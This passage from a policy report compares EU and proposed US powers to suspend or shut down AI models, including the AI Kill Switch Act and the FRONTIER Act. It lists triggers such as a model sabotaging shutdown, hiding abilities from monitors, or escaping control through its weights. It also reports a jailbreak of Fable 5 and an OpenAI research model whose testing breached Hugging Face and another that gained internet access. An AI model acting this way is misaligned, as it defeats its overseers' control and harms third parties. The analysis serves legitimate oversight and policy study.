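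Providers also have a right to be heard. The AI Act gives them the protections in an older law on product checks, according to a recital quoted on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page. That law, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), requires an authority to state the exact grounds for its decision and give the company at least 10 working days to respond. In an urgent case the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review its decision.

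A provider can refuse the request and risk a fine under *Article 101* of up to 3% of its turnover, which Christoph estimates would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to send the provider its preliminary findings, give it at least 21 days to reply and, if asked, show it the documents behind them, so a provider willing to risk the fine could keep a dangerous model on sale for weeks. The Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

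The procedural rules give the Commission a faster power for emergencies. It can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. These rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

This is the closest European equivalent of Lutnick's letter. A provider might challenge it, because Article 101 lets the Commission adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may end in a fine, and an order keeping a model off the market seems to go beyond procedure. The Commission also needs a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the AI Act, so danger alone isn't enough. That requirement may be easy to meet, since providers of the most advanced models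 must assess and reduce systemic risks, and a dangerous model suggests that its provider failed to do so.

Models that were on the market before August 2025 have a longer grace period, with full enforcement beginning in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. GPT-4o is one of these models, and OpenAI plans to close the model's last API versions more than six months before full enforcement begins.

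Christoph also doubts that the AI Office has enough staff, citing a Pour Demain report that recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The closest precedent he gives is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened cases against X, TikTok and others soon after that law began to apply to them, but none led to a fine in the first year. Given that record and its smaller staff, the AI Office is unlikely to get a model withdrawn within hours.

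### Duties along the chain for high-risk systems

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, which include software for sensitive decisions, such as hiring, and AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. These rules require companies throughout the supply chain to act on problems they know about without waiting for a regulator.

Suppose a software firm builds a tool on Claude that ranks job applicants, and a reseller supplies it to a bank. Under the Act, the software firm is the provider of the system, the reseller is a distributor and the bank is a deployer. The bank notices that the tool is rejecting qualified applicants because of their ethnic background.

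1. Under *Article 26*, the bank must stop using the tool and tell the software firm or the reseller, as well as the national authority.
2. Under *Article 20*, the software firm must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the tool and inform the reseller and, where applicable, the bank.
3. Under the Future of Life Institute's *Article 24*, the reseller must stop supplying the tool until it meets the rules. It must also correct, withdraw or recall the copies it has already supplied, or make sure that someone else in the chain does.

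National authorities can also order a company to withdraw or recall a risky system within a set period under Article 79, which SpringLex reproduces. Article 83 gives them similar powers if the company doesn't correct faulty paperwork in time, such as a missing declaration of conformity.

This is much closer to the process the June suspension lacked. GitLab left Fable 5 on its menu after Anthropic had withdrawn it, and APIYI's customers saw an error message with advice to try again. If there had been a duty to pass warnings down the chain, these companies would at least have known what was happening. But the duty applies to high-risk systems, and a general chatbot or coding agent usually isn't one. Anthropic wouldn't be the provider of the hiring tool in the example either, because it supplied only the model inside the tool.

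*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also postponed these duties. For standalone systems, such as the hiring tool, they will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and for AI in regulated products, from 2 August 2028. The law firm CMS attributes the delay to late technical standards and guidance and to the slow creation of national authorities. Until the duties apply, a bank that discovers such a fault does not have to stop using the tool under Article 26, although other laws, such as those against discrimination, may give it good reason to.

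### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require large AI companies to be able to switch their models off and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

It covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company has to comply if it runs such a system, offers it to others over the internet and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. The Secretary would have to update these definitions within 90 days of the law's passage and then every year.

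Each covered company would have to maintain the ability to stop the model from running, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. In writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would have to consider a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", a phrase that recalls the 2023 proposal by O'Brien and colleagues. Its measures include:

- slowing the model down or limiting its computing power
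- disabling one of its abilities
- suspending it or shutting it down
- moving the work that depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version

The Secretary would also have to consider whether such a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. This matters most for a model that has been in use for a year, because shutting it down suddenly might do more harm than a few hours of reduced service.

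The emergency power has a narrower trigger. The Secretary must determine, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that one of four kinds of incident has occurred:

- The model sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It did something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
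- It hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- It escaped control, for instance by gaining unauthorised access to its own weights or by changing its safety restrictions.

Three of these don't require anyone to have been hurt, so the Secretary could act on an early warning that a model was resisting control. It would be harder to act early on misuse by people. When Amazon's researchers jailbroke Fable 5, the model wasn't resisting control and nobody died or lost $100 million, so their finding would probably not have justified an order under Lieu's bill. An order would be just as hard to justify if a model was about to help someone carry out a far worse attack.

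A company that received an order would have to preserve the weights and usage records, notify operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it had complied. The government would then check that it had, inspecting the company's premises if necessary. In June nobody published the time when the last route to Fable 5 closed, and the requirement to confirm compliance would probably have produced one.

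The company would have few safeguards. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its issue. The order would have no expiry date, and the Secretary would have no duty to review it unless the company asked. Ignoring an order could cost $20 million a day, and other violations could cost up to $2 million a day.

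### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Obernolte's FRONTIER Act is mainly about safety reports, audits and licensed inspectors, but section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Secretary could block all use of the model or only use by certain people, for certain purposes or through certain channels. For example, an order could leave Fable 5 available in the United States or block it on just one cloud platform.

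The Secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways. It might help someone with a weapon, including a cyber weapon, when that help isn't publicly available. It might, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Or it might evade the control of its developer or user.

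The public evidence against Fable 5 would probably not have met this high standard. It consisted of several minor flaws and one exploit, which fall far short of $1 billion in damage. Commerce would have had to show that the same technique could draw out the much greater abilities of Mythos, and the two sides never settled whether it could.

An order would start as a provisional one and could then become final:

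1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary view of the evidence. The developer normally gets notice, a hearing and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explains in writing why the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has 10 days to apply for an expedited hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the application. The Secretary has to share the evidence and prove that it is adequate.
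3. The provisional order lapses seven days after that decision or 45 days after the developer received it, whichever is sooner.
4. To keep the model off for longer, the Secretary must issue a final order before then, with written reasons. It lasts 90 days and can be renewed on a new finding.

Under Obernolte's bill, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. Commerce could therefore have repeated the whole 18-day suspension of Fable 5 without a judge considering whether the evidence justified it.

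Anthropic would still have been better off under a provisional order, which must state its preliminary basis, the conditions for lifting it and any repair that would solve the problem. The developer can apply to have the order lifted at any time, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. Congress, which got no such notice in June, would receive a copy of the order within three days.

Two gaps weaken these protections. First, the Secretary must apply published testing methods before making the formal finding, but only "if the Secretary has published methods", so a Secretary who never publishes any does not have to meet this requirement. Second, the bill makes section 8 the government's exclusive way to restrict a model only when the ground is imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick's letter relied on a different ground, the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models. A future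 Secretary could try to avoid the hearing by using export law again and arguing that the restriction was not based on catastrophic risk.

### Clouds, resellers and downloaded copies

The laws differ most in whom they bind besides the provider.

| Layer | EU AI Act, Article 93 | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Bound | Bound above the revenue threshold | Bound |
| Cloud host or agent platform | Not addressed | Bound above the revenue threshold | Bound if it knows of the order and is working with the provider |
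| Small reseller | Not addressed | Not bound | Same as a cloud host |
| Enterprise administrator | Not addressed | Not bound | Probably not bound |
| Person running a downloaded copy | Not addressed | Not bound | Probably not bound |

The Commission can make an Article 93 request only to a provider, which would then have to get its cloud hosts to comply. That worked with AWS in June, but it would be harder when the provider and host disagree, as OpenAI and Microsoft do about sales to China.

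Lieu's bill is stronger here because a cloud company that earns enough from a model must be able to shut it off and must obey orders addressed to the company itself. The Secretary could order Amazon or Microsoft directly. APIYI and other small resellers would fall below the $500 million threshold, but they would still lose the model when their supplier stopped serving it.

Obernolte's bill uses wording common in court injunctions. An order binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone else who knows about it and "acts in concert or participation" with them. AWS, which sells Claude under a contract with Anthropic, would clearly be covered once it knew of an order. But the Secretary has to publish final orders and doesn't have to publish provisional ones, so a reseller might not hear of a provisional order unless someone told it. Lieu's bill handles this better by requiring the company to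 notify its operators and users.

All of these laws are hard to apply to models whose weights have been published. The AI Act counts a company as a provider even if it gives its model away. The Act exempts some free and open-source AI systems, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, but that exemption doesn't extend to models, and Article 93 has no exception for open models. The Commission could therefore ask Moonshot to recall Kimi K3. Moonshot could delete its own download page, but copies that people had already downloaded would remain. Moonshot might also not answer the Commission, since DeepSeek once told Italy's regulator that European law didn't apply to it.

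Lieu's bill doesn't cover a company that only publishes weights, because it doesn't run the model for anyone. A cloud that rents out the same weights could be covered if it earned enough from them. The cloud is a sensible place to intervene, since K3 is too large for most people to run at home.

An order under Obernolte's bill would automatically extend to altered versions of the model, including fine-tuned, compressed and merged ones, and to new models trained largely on the banned model's answers. This would stop a developer from changing a few weights and releasing the model under another name. But it wouldn't increase the number of people who must obey the order. A hobbyist who had merged a downloaded copy with another model, as people did with WizardLM-2, probably wouldn't be bound, because they would be working alone. It is less clear whether a cloud provider that downloaded the weights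 without any contract would be acting "in concert" with the model's developer.

Both American bills could also fail to cover a capable model trained with little computing power. Under Obernolte's bill, officials may raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, so a growing number of dangerous models could fall below the threshold.

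### What officials should have to prove first

Maldonado argues that American officials should follow a published procedure before they switch off a model, with written notice, time to respond and repair the fault, set deadlines and an appeal. She also wants Congress to write the executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, into law so that a later administration couldn't easily reverse it. That order came ten days before Lutnick's letter, which relied on export law instead. She thinks any new law should keep companies' reports of severe jailbreaks confidential, so that companies have less reason to hide the jailbreaks.

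Maldonado bases her proposal on how the software industry handles security flaws. The government would tell the company about the jailbreak in confidence and give it a fixed period to repair its safeguards. If the repair failed, officials could restrict the dangerous behaviour or limit the model to approved users. They would shut the model down for everyone only if there were a credible risk of catastrophe. Maldonado points out that Mythos 5 came back with access limited to approved users, about 100 vetted American institutions.

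Commerce could probably have started with that arrangement for Mythos, because Anthropic already limited the model to chosen partners. Fable 5 is a harder case because it was on public sale. Anthropic announced its new filter 18 days after the order, so a repair period of that length would have left the model on sale with a known way past its safeguards. Whether that would have been reasonable or reckless depends on whether Anthropic or the government was right about the flaw. The procedure would still need someone to judge at the start how severe a jailbreak is.

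Maldonado also thinks such powers work fully only on closed models that a company hosts. For open models, she wants any required evaluation to happen before publication. Obernolte's bill could support this, since it counts making a model available for copying as deployment and would let the Secretary block an upload that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. For foreign models, Maldonado suggests the government may need sanctions or remedies under international law.

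Her most demanding proposal follows from this, and would turn the formula for a withdrawal's benefit into a legal test. Before officials restrict an American closed model, they should have to show that the dangerous ability isn't already available in an open or foreign one. If it is, she argues, the restriction adds no security and pushes users towards models that American authorities can't monitor or switch off.

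The test makes sense for misuse, but proving that no other model has an ability takes time. Anthropic spent up to two weeks comparing models on the tasks in Amazon's report. In an emergency, officials would do better to issue a provisional order first and run the comparison during its 45 days, which would be long enough.

It is poorly suited to loss of control. If a model is evading its developer's control, the existence of another model with the same abilities is no reason to leave the first one running, because two such models are more dangerous than one.

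The FRONTIER Act has a weaker version of the test. It excludes risks from information that people can already get in much the same form, but only if they can get it from "a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). Kimi K2.7's discovery of the same flaws as Fable 5 wouldn't count under that exclusion. Anthropic could point to the definition of catastrophic risk, which covers a model's help with a weapon only if that help isn't "publicly available", and argue that anyone can download Kimi. The draft doesn't settle which reading is right, and Commerce and Anthropic would probably have argued over this point in June.

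### Stopping a model before its release

A model can do damage before its developer releases it. In July 2026, OpenAI's internal testing led to a breach of Hugging Face. No cloud provider or platform could have stopped the breach by removing the model from its offerings.

The AI Kill Switch Act probably wouldn't have helped, because none of the four kinds of incident it covers counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. The exemption is useful because testers try to provoke sabotage and deception, and a company that had to report each success as an emergency might test less. But the exemption should cover only what a model does inside a test, and Hugging Face was outside the test.

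A lawyer could argue that the exemption doesn't apply to such a breach, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment" and an environment that lets a model break into another company isn't controlled. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that its work fell into that category. Congress could close the gap by limiting the exemption to effects that stay within the test.

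The EU's power is similarly limited, since restricting, withdrawing and recalling all apply to a provider's products on the market. The Commission could use interim measures to block a launch, and providers must tell it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. But neither the interim measures nor the duty to notify clearly lets the Commission stop a company from running an unreleased model on its own servers.

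Under Obernolte's bill, the Secretary could suspend a model's development or internal use. It is unclear whether the bill covers a model early in its training, because the model may not yet have used 10²⁶ operations.

OpenAI has meanwhile paused some of its own work twice. In August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). From 20 September to 1 October, it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company's frontier training now runs without live internet access. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

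Anthropic took more than four hours to close Fable 5 after Lutnick's letter, but comparing that with OpenAI's 35 seconds makes OpenAI's system look better than it should. The 35 seconds are counted from when someone gives the order, while most of Anthropic's delay in June came before anyone started to close the model. OpenAI also had to stop only its own computers and had no customers to warn.

The government could order such a halt only if it knew about the danger. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. They would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to tell law enforcement if the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Licensed inspectors at the largest companies would also have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk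 to the Secretary within 72 hours. The bill lists "loss of control" of a model as a critical incident but doesn't define it, so OpenAI might not have had to report a research model that gained limited internet access.
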